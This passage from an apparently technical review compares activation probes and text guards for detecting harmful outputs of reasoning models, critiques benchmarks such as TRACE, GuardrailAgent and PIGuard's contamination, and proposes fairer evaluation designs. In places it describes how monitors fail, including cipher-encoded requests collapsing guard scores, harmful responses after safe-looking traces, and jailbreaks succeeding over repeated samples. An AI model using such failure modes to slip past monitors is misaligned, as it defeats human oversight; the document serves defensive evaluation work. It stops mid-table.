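The missing comparison is between a probe and a capable language model that reads the text and has been trained on the same labels. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave four open models small trainable add-ons that switch on after a conversation ends and answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour. In one condition, the add-on could use the activations from the original conversation. In another, the model read the same conversation pasted into a single message, which kept the text but changed the activations.

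The add-ons reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations and 0.95 to 0.97 with the pasted text. On average over each test set, the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the strongest control, although the gain could be larger on examples where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. Training on the labels mattered far more than access to the original activations, since a zero-shot baseline reached only 0.64 to 0.80.

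Oldfield and colleagues studied flattery and prompt injection with reasoning switched off, so their results are only indirect evidence about harmful responses. They also had the source model do the rereading, and an unrelated model might do worse. I still expect a well-trained text monitor to close much of the 17-point gap on StrongREJECT.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models, including recent Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, to predict whether a response would be harmful. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, while probes that pooled the whole sequence, by keeping the highest value of each learned feature, averaged 92.5%. Three language models that read the traces scored between 66% and 88%. This comparison has a similar imbalance to the previous one, because the probes were trained on the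 task and the language models were not.

The pooling result suggests that the probe by Chan and colleagues, which reads one token at a time, might improve with pooling. But the two sets of AUROCs are not comparable. Chrabąszcz and colleagues test on a mix of harmless and harmful prompts, and their pooled probe reads the prompt as well as the trace, so it can score well by recognising harmful requests. Probes trained only on whether existing texts were harmful did nearly as well as probes trained on the model's own behaviour (95.9% against 97.2% for Qwen3-14B), which suggests that much of what the probes detect is harmful content rather than the model's intention to comply.

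Probes are most relevant when a harmful response follows a safe-looking trace, because the trace gives a text guard little to detect. In these cases, the pooled probe caught about 40% of the harmful responses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is well above chance but still misses most of them.

### Predicting before the reasoning ends

Chan and colleagues tested early prediction by applying the probe to part of a trace and scoring its predictions against the response that followed the whole trace. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They conclude that reliable prediction requires roughly half the trace. For the two distilled DeepSeek models, performance levelled off.

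Chan and colleagues also trained separate probes for particular distances ahead. After 30 to 40 sentences, these probes predicted the response 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, F1 fell to between 35 and 40 for distant predictions. The original probe outperformed the specialised ones, although it had only learned to predict the response that would come immediately. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model's response is determined early. The difference may instead be due to training data, since each specialised probe could use only one example per prompt, while the original probe had dozens.

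To show that activations during reasoning add information, a study needs a control probe on the model's activations before reasoning starts. The result at 0% of the trace is close to this control, and its F1 of about 50 shows that some of the signal is present from the beginning. But that probe was trained on activations during reasoning, so its score probably understates how well a probe trained for that position could do.

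Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe to predict whether a model will eventually refuse or comply, using the last-layer state at the first token of the reasoning trace. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 on four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A classifier given only the text of that first token performed close to chance.

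That control rules out the first word as the explanation, but the prompt could still explain the result. The state at the first token depends on the whole prompt, so the probe may have learned which kinds of request each model tends to refuse. A text classifier trained on the prompts might learn the same thing. The section on misleading cues covers probes that learn wording.

The reasoning also usually did not change whether the model refused or complied. Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20% of their length and sampled eight responses from each. Disagreement among the eight averaged below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (all eight agree) to 1 (an even split between refusing and complying). Switching reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful.

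This is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Chan and colleagues found. The studies used different models and measures, and Chan and colleagues made their early predictions with a probe trained on later activations. To compare the two stages directly, researchers could train one probe on activations from before the reasoning and another on activations from after it, then score both on the same responses. If the first probe does about as well, a provider could run the check once, before the reasoning, and save the compute needed to generate it.

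### The same protocol in 2026

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reused this protocol in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Their source model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was one of the five that Chan and colleagues had tested, but one of their two text monitors, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was more recent.

Their main aim was to make traces more informative, so they fine-tuned the source model with a reward for traces that make the response that followed more likely than other traces for the same prompt would. The reward uses no safety labels or monitor feedback. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after this training. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe responses, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

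| Balanced accuracy, before → after | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The probe still outperformed both text monitors, but it beat the newer one by only 4.0 to 7.6 points before the training and 3.7 to 5.6 points after it. Both text monitors again worked from instructions alone, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as the original. Anwar and colleagues also used a single split of the data into training and test questions, so gaps of this size are uncertain.

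Improving the traces helped about as much as using a better detector. After the training, Qwen3.5 scored between 69.8% and 74.6% from text, close to the probe's scores on the original model. A provider that can retrain its model might therefore be able to keep a monitor whose evidence people can read. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained model wrote different traces and gave fewer unsafe responses on two of the three benchmarks.

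F1 for safe responses is even less informative here than in the original study. Between 69% and 78% of responses were now safe, so always answering "safe" would have scored between 82 and 88. Before the training, the probe scored about 80 on each benchmark, which is below that baseline but higher than the 56.3 that Chan and colleagues reported for the same model on StrongREJECT.

The change in the mix of labels is puzzling. On StrongREJECT, this model's responses were unsafe about 77% of the time according to Chan and colleagues, 53% according to Yun and colleagues, and 31% according to Anwar and colleagues. Differences in sampling settings and judges could both contribute. Comparing a probe's scores across these studies is therefore risky, even for the same model and prompts.

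### Using a probe in practice

A probe needs activations, which customers of closed models cannot get, and it works only with the model that produced its training data. Its weights correspond to particular directions in that model's activations, and another model may represent the same information differently or use vectors of another length. Even fine-tuning can matter, as Ri and colleagues found when safety training on traces from other models lowered the AUROC of their first-token probe by 0.11 on average. A provider should therefore retest its probe after every model update, though retraining takes little work if 100 labelled examples are enough. A probe can also fail on new prompts. One that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained for Gemma 4 had an AUROC of 30.7% on a different dataset, worse than random scoring.

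Whether a correct flag prevents harm depends on what the model would have done without it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) therefore counts the requests that a monitor misses and the model answers.

Reviewers may find a probe's flags hard to check. A guard that reads the trace can point to the paragraph that contains the harmful instructions, but a probe gives only a probability. The provider could plot that probability sentence by sentence, but the sentence where it rises may be harmless, because the prediction is about a response the model hasn't written yet. If the provider stops the model, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. To measure false alarms, the provider would have to let the model finish a sample of the flagged cases without showing the user, and label the responses.

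## Comparing response and reasoning detectors on equal terms

Response-level and reasoning-level detectors usually differ in size, training data and policy as well as in their input text, so any of these differences could explain why one outperforms another. To measure how much a given text helps detection, an evaluator has to vary the text and keep everything else the same.

### Four inputs and two labels

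The evaluator starts with one set of outputs, each with separate labels for the response and the trace. They train four copies of the same base model on the same rows to predict the response label. One copy receives only the prompt, one the prompt and response, one the prompt and trace, and one all three. They then train four more copies in the same way to predict the trace label, and test all eight on the same held-out outputs. Sreedhar and colleagues also held the base model and training data constant when they tested whether a guard should reason.

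Suppose the detectors have the following recall when each flags 1% of safe items. The figures are invented.

| Input | Unsafe responses caught | Unsafe traces caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 35% | 40% |
| Prompt and response | 80% | 55% |
| Prompt and trace | 65% | 78% |
| Prompt, trace and response | 83% | 79% |

Adding the trace to the prompt and response improves detection of unsafe responses by 3 points, from 80% to 83%. The prompt and trace together beat the prompt alone by 30 points, which matters to a provider that wants to predict an unsafe response before the model writes it. On trace labels, adding the trace to the prompt and response raises recall by 24 points, which shows how much harmful reasoning a response-level detector would miss. Neither of these larger gains shows that reading traces catches unsafe responses that a response-level detector misses.

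I expect the difference, 3 points here, to be small in most real studies too. A response label depends only on the prompt and response, so a perfect judge of those two texts would learn nothing more from the trace. The trace helps only when the detector is worse than that judge, for example when the response is in a code that the model worked out in its trace. The difference could even be negative, because a longer input gives a small detector more to get wrong. In that case the detector used the trace badly, and the trace could still contain useful information.

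This argument depends on the judge having labelled the responses without reading the traces. A judge who reads an alarming trace before an ambiguous answer may be more likely to call the answer unsafe, which would give an unfair advantage to a detector that also reads the trace. In *TRACE*, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the annotating models saw the prompt, trace and response together when labelling them. Anyone who runs the four-input design on this data should first have someone relabel the responses without the traces.

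Each input also needs its own training run. If a detector is trained on all three texts and then tested without one, its score may understate what the other two can predict, as happened when Llama Guard received prompts without responses.

The design is harder to apply to activation probes. A source model can draw on its reasoning trace at every token of its response, so a probe on the response tokens has indirect access to the trace. For a true prompt-and-response condition, the evaluator has to rerun the model on the prompt and response without the trace and record the new activations.

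A 3-point difference could also come from chance in training. *SALLIE* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare two methods of detecting attacks from hidden states. The test counts the items that only one method gets right. If 45 such items split 30 to 15, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 3.6%. Across three random seeds on Gemma 3, one method missed fewer text attacks with one seed and the other missed fewer with two, and all three differences were statistically significant. A significant result from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one input is better. Repeating each training run three to five times would show how much the scores vary.

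### What TRACE measured

The benchmark by Wu and colleagues has 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public collections. S-Eval supplied requests in nine risk categories, including versions disguised by ten attack strategies, and WildChat supplied real conversations that its creators had labelled safe. Four small open models answered the prompts: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and an abliterated copy of each.

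This should have produced 7,972 sets of prompt, trace and response, but Wu and colleagues removed those without a trace or response, leaving 5,000. The 37% they removed may differ from the rest. For example, if models often reached their 6,000-token limit before answering, the benchmark would have too few long traces.

DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 labelled each text by majority vote and quoted the words that supported their labels. People relabelled a text if none of the models in the majority had quoted it accurately. To check the benchmark's labels, people also relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen items, and the two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84.

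Wu and colleagues then tested 18 guards. The table compares the guards' results with those of a detector that flags every item. That detector's F1 is 2p / (1 + p) when a share p of the items is unsafe.

| Text | Share unsafe | F1 from flagging everything | Mean F1 of 18 guards | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 57% | 72.6% | 75.75% | 91.17% |
| Traces | 46% | 63.0% | 66.31% | 84.26% |
| Responses | 45% | 62.1% | 70.53% | 86.11% |

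Fourteen guards scored highest on prompts, lower on responses and lowest on traces. Wu and colleagues conclude that traces are the hardest to judge. But a larger share of the prompts is unsafe, which makes a high F1 easier to get. The guards' mean F1 exceeds the score from flagging everything by 3.1 points on prompts, 3.3 on traces and 8.5 on responses. Subtracting this baseline is a crude correction, but it removes the apparent advantage of prompts over traces.

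The 57% is the unsafe share of distinct prompts. The share among scored prompts seems to be slightly lower, since PolyGuard's reported precision, recall and false-alarm rate imply about 53%. At that share, flagging everything would score 69.6%, and the guards' lead on prompts would be 6.1 points. The gap between prompts and traces would still shrink from 9.4 points to less than 3.

The gap between responses and traces is better supported, but it varies a lot between guards. Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and the three Qwen3Guard models account for about four-fifths of the total gap. YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard on both kinds of text, caught 89.4% of unsafe responses with a 14.8% false alarm rate, and 86.4% of unsafe traces with a 15.8% false alarm rate. These rates don't depend directly on how many items are unsafe, so traces seem slightly harder for this guard.

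Results from Yun and colleagues also show that comparing F1 scores between reasoning traces and final answers can be misleading. OpenAI's moderation service was 5 points less accurate on traces than on answers, yet its F1 was 3 points higher on traces. This can happen when a larger share of traces than answers is unsafe.

None of these results shows whether the trace or the response better predicts an unsafe response. The benchmark scored guards' trace verdicts against trace labels and their response verdicts against response labels. These scores correspond to the 78% and 80% in the invented table, which come from different columns. A guard could judge traces very well, but its trace verdicts could still be useless for finding unsafe responses if the two kinds of harm occurred in different outputs. The published totals can't rule this out because they don't show how many outputs are unsafe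 in both parts. The dataset is public, so another team could count the overlap and score trace verdicts against response labels.

### Evidence and encoded requests

Four of the guards also generate explanations for their verdicts. Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with the quoted evidence using token-level F1, which is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both texts. YuFeng-XGuard scored highest, with 11.7% on prompts, 14.9% on traces and 13.7% on responses.

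This measure penalizes a guard for explaining its decision in its own words. A 60-token explanation that contains all 20 tokens of the evidence scores only 50%, and one that contains 5 of them scores 12.5%. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the guard relied on the wrong passage. In one published example, though, a guard labelled all three texts correctly but its explanations failed to identify the relevant evidence. A text guard can show reviewers where the harm is, but this may be less of an advantage over a probe than it seems.

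The guards did much worse on requests disguised with a cipher or another encoding. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on traces fell from 84.3% to 38.9%, and two Qwen3Guard models scored zero. The highest F1 on these traces was 55.5%, from two ShieldGemma models. Their scores were identical on prompts, traces and responses, as we'd expect if both models flagged everything. If they did, the scores imply that about 31% of the encoded prompts, 38% of the traces and 25% of the responses were labeled unsafe. Since these prompts came from a collection of risky requests, 31% seems low. The annotating models may also have failed to decode some of them, which would make the labels less reliable here than on the benchmark as a whole.

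### Length, wording and tuning

An input limit can make a useful trace appear to reduce a detector's performance. Suppose a detector accepts 2,048 tokens and an output has a 100-token prompt, a 3,000-token trace and a 400-token response. If the software joins the texts in that order and cuts off the end, the combined input loses the whole response and about a third of the trace. A detector given only the prompt and response would still receive the entire response and would probably do better.

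The simplest solution is to use a base model that can process nearly every output in full. If none is available, the evaluator can keep the prompt and response intact and remove the middle of the trace. They should report how many outputs they shortened for each input and repeat the comparison on the outputs that fit in full.

Policy wording can affect the results just as much. Many guards' instructions refer to the assistant's response, so a guard given a trace in place of the response may apply the wrong standard. The instructions for all four inputs should use the same definition of harm and differ only in how they name the texts. In the ReasoningShield tests, the choice of policy changed GPT-4o's F1 by almost 12 points, four times the gain from the trace in the invented example.

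Both detectors should also be tuned with equal effort, using the same number of settings, the same validation data and the same rule for choosing among settings. *PGuard* (2026) presents a detector from Alibaba that reads activations from several layers of the source model. Its developers set thresholds on validation data, separately for prompts and responses, but ran most competing guards with their default settings. With a 9-billion-parameter source model, PGuard's best average F1 on text responses was 0.860, compared with 0.866 for the largest generative Qwen3Guard and 0.881 for YuFeng-XGuard. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard might have scored further ahead of PGuard with the same tuning.

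### What reading the trace costs

With a 100-token prompt, a 2,000-token trace and a 400-token response, a detector that reads everything processes 2,500 tokens, while one that skips the trace processes 500. A provider could therefore run a response-level detector about five times as large for roughly the same computation. Using the same model for every input isolates the value of the trace, but a provider choosing a detector also needs to compare the full-input detector with the best response-level detector that uses the same amount of computation.

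Repeated checks can take far more computation than a single check. In an efficiency test for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the generative guard reclassified the whole text after every 32 new tokens. Checking a 2,000-token trace this way takes 63 passes and processes about 64,000 tokens in total, unless the software can reuse earlier computation. The streaming version processes each token once.

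A detector that reads activations avoids most of this extra compute. With a 122-billion-parameter source model, *PGuard* reports a loss of 0.8% to 2.3% in output speed. Running a separate large guard raised total compute to as much as 2.7 times that of the source model alone. But the F1 scores in that comparison match those for the 9-billion-parameter source model, which suggests that the comparison used this smaller model. It is about as large as the guards. The same guard would add a much smaller percentage to the compute of a very large source model, so these ratios are hard to interpret without the sizes of both models.

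### Credit for stopping early

A reasoning-level detector can stop the model before it begins its response. This is a benefit, but it shouldn't count towards recall or F1, because a fast detector can offset missed harm in a score that rewards both accuracy and speed. It is clearer to compare recall on response labels first, at the same false-alarm rate over complete outputs, and then report when each detector flagged the outputs.

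*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports these measures separately for its sentence-by-sentence monitor. It gives F1 on complete text, the share of unsafe outputs flagged within the first few sentences, the average position of the first flag, and the share of safe outputs flagged at any point. Averaged over five benchmarks, the monitor flagged 90.5% of unsafe outputs within two sentences and 7.4% of safe outputs at some point.

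The same study shows why F1 on complete text is not enough. On StreamSafe, the researchers' own test set of outputs with reasoning traces, the generative Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 95.3% on complete text. When it is run after each sentence, it flags 45.4% of safe outputs at least once. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes errors of this kind to missing context, since a monitor that decides early does not have the text that follows. In a trace, the model may go on to reject the idea that triggered the flag.

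Measures of timing can also mislead. Of the unsafe responses that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of tokens. This figure excludes the unsafe responses it missed. If it detected 85% of unsafe responses, for example, it would have flagged only 73% of all unsafe responses that early.

Some early flags may also depend more on the prompt than on the response. One version of PGuard starts with a summary of the prompt and updates it as the response grows, so it could flag the first few tokens mainly because the request looked harmful. A prompt-only detector can raise every flag before the first token, so it would get a perfect timing score. To credit early detection from the trace, an evaluator should therefore count only the harmful outputs that a prompt-only detector misses at the same false-alarm rate.

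A stricter measure is whether the guard flags the right place. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that for about 86% of responses, the first token the streaming guard flagged was in the sentence that people had marked as unsafe. For outputs with reasoning, it reports that the guard detected harm within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. These are different measures, so we can't use the two percentages to determine how much harder it is to locate harm in a trace.

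Stopping unsafe outputs early usually saves little computation. Suppose 1,000 outputs each have a 1,500-token reasoning trace and a 500-token response, and 40 of the responses are unsafe. If a reasoning-level detector catches 28 of them, each after 600 tokens, it saves 28 × 1,400 = 39,200 tokens, or about 2% of the total. A response-level detector that runs only on the complete response saves no tokens but might catch 34. Tokens saved by wrongly stopping a safe output should not count as a benefit.

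A response-level detector can also protect users if the provider holds the text back until the check is complete. In that case, the main practical benefit of deciding earlier is a shorter wait.

Some outputs that a detector stops early would have ended in a refusal anyway. An evaluator could estimate how many by using the method of Ri and colleagues to sample several responses from each trace at the point where the detector would stop it. If two of eight responses are unsafe, stopping there prevents 0.25 harmful responses on average, so counting it as one would overstate the detector's benefit.

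### Combining the two signals

A trace detector could catch harm that a response detector misses, even if it performs worse overall. Suppose each detector flags 1% of safe outputs, and they classify 100 unsafe responses as follows.

| | Trace detector flags | Trace detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Response detector flags | 62 | 18 |
| Response detector misses | 8 | 12 |

A provider that flags an output when either detector does would catch 88 of the 100 unsafe outputs, compared with 80 for the response detector alone. But the two detectors may flag different safe outputs, so the combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%. If the response detector alone would catch 86 at a 2% false-alarm rate, the trace detector adds only 2 rather than 8. The evaluator could also tighten both thresholds until the combination flags 1% of safe outputs, then compare its recall with the original 80%.

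*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, describes a fast classifier that scores each request and a slower generative model that judges those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast classifier and generative judge | 94.4% | 14.8% |

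Lowering the classifier's threshold gives almost the same result as the combination without a second model, though the combination looks much better than the classifier at its higher threshold. The difference between 14.8% and 16.2% is only three of the 210 harmless requests. On a smaller sample, the judge alone caught 96.7% at the combination's false-alarm rate. The paper concludes that the combination is useful because it runs the judge on only about a third of requests. This takes less compute than judging every request, but more than using the classifier alone with the lower threshold.

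This arrangement is called a cascade, and the errors it can correct depend on which items it passes on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears items with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Moving the thresholds further apart takes more compute, but the language model can correct both missed harm and false alarms between them. The cascade in *PGuard* sends on only the outputs that its first detector flags, so the second detector can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed harm. Adding the second detector raised PGuard's average score on a jailbreak test from 95.16 to 96.72, and all of the gain came from precision.

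*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best evidence that combining two signals can catch more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. Anthropic's researchers tested a probe, two text classifiers, and pairs of these, using a weighted average of the two scores for each pair. They ran about 7,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe and the larger text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two text classifiers together. This may be because the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were.

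The researchers chose the weights using the test set, which favours the pairs over the single detectors. This probably had little effect on the best pair, because equal weights were nearly optimal for it. More importantly, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so equal refusal rates on WildChat don't guarantee equal rates for scientists. The experiment also combined activations with text, so it doesn't show that adding a reasoning trace to a response would help.

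In the production system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. This takes about one-eighth of the computation that an earlier cascade needed. The evidence that it also protects better is much weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier rate, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck.

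A detector can improve a combined system even if it is less accurate than the other detector in it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a cascade of a probe and a less accurate text monitor did better than either alone. An evaluator who rejects a trace detector because it scores worse than a response detector could therefore miss a combination that does better than both.

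The evaluator should also compare any combination of separate trace and response detectors with the single detector that reads all three texts. Because separate detectors judge the trace and response independently, they may miss harm that depends on both, such as a response that makes sense only with a code explained in the trace. If the single detector does no better at the same false-alarm rate, separate detectors may be more practical because the provider can check the trace before the model writes the response.

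## Testing across datasets, source models and attack types

Even a fair comparison covers only one collection of requests, attacks and source models. A provider's users will send other requests, in other languages and disguised in other ways, and the provider will probably soon replace the source model. To estimate how well a detector will work under these conditions, an evaluator excludes one kind of material from training, such as one type of attack, and tests the detector on it.

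### What each held-out test shows

| Kept out of training | What a good score suggests | What training and test data may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests | The detector has not just memorised particular requests | Dataset, attack types, source models and labelling policy |
| A whole dataset | It works on text that other people collected and labelled | Requests or attack templates that both datasets copied from elsewhere |
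| A source model | It works on another model's style of writing | Requests and topics |
| An attack type | It recognises harm in an unfamiliar disguise | Requests, and features of related attacks |
| A language | It recognises harm in that language | Translations of the training requests |
| A harm category | It applies what it learned about some harms to others | Attack formats, and closely related categories |

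Switching to a new dataset usually changes the topics, attacks, source models and labelling policy together. This makes it a reasonable test of how a detector will perform in deployment, but it makes failures hard to explain. If recall falls from 90% to 60%, the detector may have failed on unfamiliar attacks, or the new annotators may have used a stricter definition of harm. Changing one factor at a time is less realistic, but it identifies the cause.

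A held-out attack type should be a whole class of attacks, such as role-play or encoding. If a detector is trained on nine role-play templates and tested on a tenth, its training data already includes the method, so its score is weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar attacks.

The simplest way to test a detector across languages is to translate the same harmful and harmless prompts, so that only the language differs. The source model has to answer the translated prompts again, because it may refuse a request in English but comply in another language. Someone then has to label the new responses. Translations also tend to lose slang and local references, so prompts written by native speakers are a useful addition.

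Holding out a harm category means removing every training item with that label, even if the item also belongs to another category. This tests whether fine-tuning on some harms helps the guard detect others. It doesn't ensure that the subject is new to the guard, since the base model's pretraining data probably included text about it.

### Splitting the data by request

Safety datasets often contain many versions of the same request. Suppose a team applies nine attacks to each of 160 harmful requests and samples four outputs from every resulting prompt, giving 5,760 outputs, or 36 per request. If the team then puts a random 20% of the outputs in the test set, practically every test output will come from a request that also has outputs in the training set. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their probe on new prompts. The following procedure prevents this overlap.

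1. Give each original request an identifier before generating anything from it. Every rewrite, translation, attack version, reasoning trace, sampled response and partial output inherits that identifier.
2. Look for requests that are nearly the same but have different identifiers, using exact matching first and then a measure of similarity. Merge the matches into one group. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together.
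3. Assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets.
4. To hold out an attack type, remove it from the training and validation sets, and test it only on requests from the test groups.
5. Choose thresholds and all other settings on the validation set.
6. Search for matches between the sets once more, and report how many remain.

Some datasets pair a harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words. Both requests should have the same identifier, because a detector trained on one has an advantage when tested on the other.

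An evaluator can separate the effects of new requests from those of new attacks by training a second detector on all the attack types and scoring both detectors on the same test groups. Suppose recall is 94% on training requests with familiar attacks, 91% on new requests with familiar attacks, and 70% on new requests with a new attack. Most of the drop then comes from the new attack. A random split would have given a recall close to 94%.

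### Overlap with a guard's training data

Careful splitting doesn't help with a guard that someone else trained, since its training data may already include the test set. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) checked fifteen detectors for this overlap. The detectors look for prompt injections hidden in emails, web pages and other text that a model reads while using tools. Only two had enough published information about their training data for an audit.

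Liu searched the training data of one detector, PIGuard, for the first 80 characters of every attack in the BIPIA benchmark and the first 120 characters of every harmless text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half and 31% of its harmless emails. Overlap in harmless items can make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

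PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA's test half, none of which appeared in the training data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Including the attacks from the training half raised this only to 97.9%. But the two halves come from the same generator and use the same kinds of email, table and code, so the 95.1% measures how well PIGuard does on new examples of familiar material, not on new kinds of data.

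Liu also found a case where overlap made little difference. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with other attacks. The second group had only nine attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on an attack's wording helps little when the surrounding text is new.

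Exact-match searches miss paraphrases and items from the same generator, which need a similarity search. Many developers do not publish their training data, so neither search is possible. In that case, the best option is to write new test items after the guard's release and compare its scores on the old and new items. A lower score on the new items may mean that the guard was trained on the old ones or on similar items, but the new items might also just be harder.

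The same check applies to detectors that look up stored examples. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with known attacks and, if the prompt passes, compares the response with known harmful responses. Its stored material includes about 2,400 attack prompts and summaries of 30 papers about attacks. Several of the attack methods in its test set appear in this material, so the test covers new prompts but mostly familiar kinds of attack. With nothing stored, the system detected 3.3% of attacks. Detection rose to 80% after it had processed about 90 attack prompts, but the later prompts used the same methods as the earlier ones.

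### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

If the source model refuses an attack prompt, the prompt is malicious but the response is safe, so a prompt detector should flag the example and a response-level detector should not.

The main measure in *GuardrailAgent* doesn't make this distinction. For N attack prompts, it is

success rate = (1/N) Σ max(y_in, y_out)

Here y_in is 1 if the detector flags the prompt and y_out is 1 if it flags the response; each is otherwise 0. An attack counts as detected if either value is 1, whether or not the attack succeeded. With ChatGLM3-6B as the source model, the system detects 93.9% of 1,440 attacks. The prompt check alone detects 93.1%, so the response check adds only 11 or 12 detections.

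Chang and colleagues also used an automated judge to identify which attacks worked, and the prompt check missed 13.7% of those. Elsewhere they report that 4.9% of all attacks both passed the prompt check and worked, so about 36% of all attacks worked. This gives the following approximate breakdown.

| Attacks | Number (calculated) | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from either part |
|---|---|---|---|
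| Worked | About 515 | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Failed | About 925 | About 97% (calculated) | About 97% (calculated) |
| All | 1,440 | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Almost two-thirds of the attacks counted in the headline figure produced no harmful response, so a detector that flagged every harmful response and nothing else would score only about 36% on this measure. A detector that flagged every attack prompt without reading any responses would score 100%.

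Including failed attacks in a test can raise or lower a detector's score. Llama Guard 4 scores 72.0% on all attacks and 64.8% on the successful ones, while OpenAI's moderation service scores 39.6% and 45.5%. The size and direction of the effect depend on which attacks the source model refuses, so correcting for it requires labelling the responses.

GuardrailAgent's response check caught 15.9% of the successful attacks that its prompt check had missed. AutoDefense, which reads only responses, caught 47.3% of all successful attacks. These percentages aren't comparable, because GuardrailAgent's prompt check had already removed the attacks it could detect. To compare the response checks, an evaluator would have to run both on every successful attack.

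Results are much clearer when the evaluator reports each detector's flags separately for successful attacks, failed attacks and harmless requests. A provider may well want to block failed attacks, for instance to slow down someone who keeps trying. But flags on failed attacks measure prompt detection and should not count towards recall on unsafe responses.

The same attack can also succeed in one sampled response and fail in another. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled up to five responses to each prompt and counted an attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The success rate rose with more samples, with most of the increase coming by about the third. We'd expect this by chance, just as false alarms build up over repeated checks. An attack that works on 20% of independent attempts will work at least once in three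 attempts 49% of the time.

This kind of success label applies to the prompt as a whole, so two of the three responses may still be refusals. Testing a response-level detector requires a label for each response. Studies that compare attack success rates also need to sample the same number of responses per prompt.

### Moving to another source model

Luo and Gowda also tested whether a detector that learns from one model's responses works on another's. Their detector weights the words and phrases in a response by how distinctive they are, then feeds the weights to a logistic regression. It had an AUROC of 0.95 when trained on a small Qwen model and tested on a larger one from the same family. The AUROC was only 0.52 when the detector was trained on the small Qwen model and tested on Gemma, and 0.60 in the opposite direction. Training on distilgpt2 and testing on Gemma gave 0.82. Luo and Gowda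 conclude that the signals transfer only partly, and best between related models.

The conclusion is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. With three samples per prompt, distilgpt2 had 16 successful outputs and Gemma had 4. AUROC averages over the unsafe items, so each of Gemma's four outputs determines a quarter of the score. Moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.25, nearly as much as the gap between 0.82 and 0.52.

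The labels are also a problem, because they came from simple rules that checked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like text. The detector relied on phrases such as "here are" and "unfortunately", so it may partly have learned to reproduce those rules. Every model also answered requests from the same dataset, so changing the source model did not necessarily change the requests.

A stronger test would give the same new requests to several source models, train the detector on outputs from all but one, and test it on the remaining model's outputs, leaving out each model in turn. The tests of ReasoningShield on commercial models' traces came closer to this design, since those models had supplied no training data. Models that rarely comply need many more attack prompts to give meaningful results.

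### Moving to another dataset

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three, which gives 12 transfers. They fine-tune an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers, to place harmful and harmless texts far apart. They then divide each kind of text into clusters and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The detector flags a new text if its nearest prototype is harmful. The baseline is a logistic regression on the same encoder.

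Both methods classified 80% to 96% of items correctly when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but they did much worse when the data came from different datasets.

| Average over 12 transfers | Logistic regression | Prototypes |
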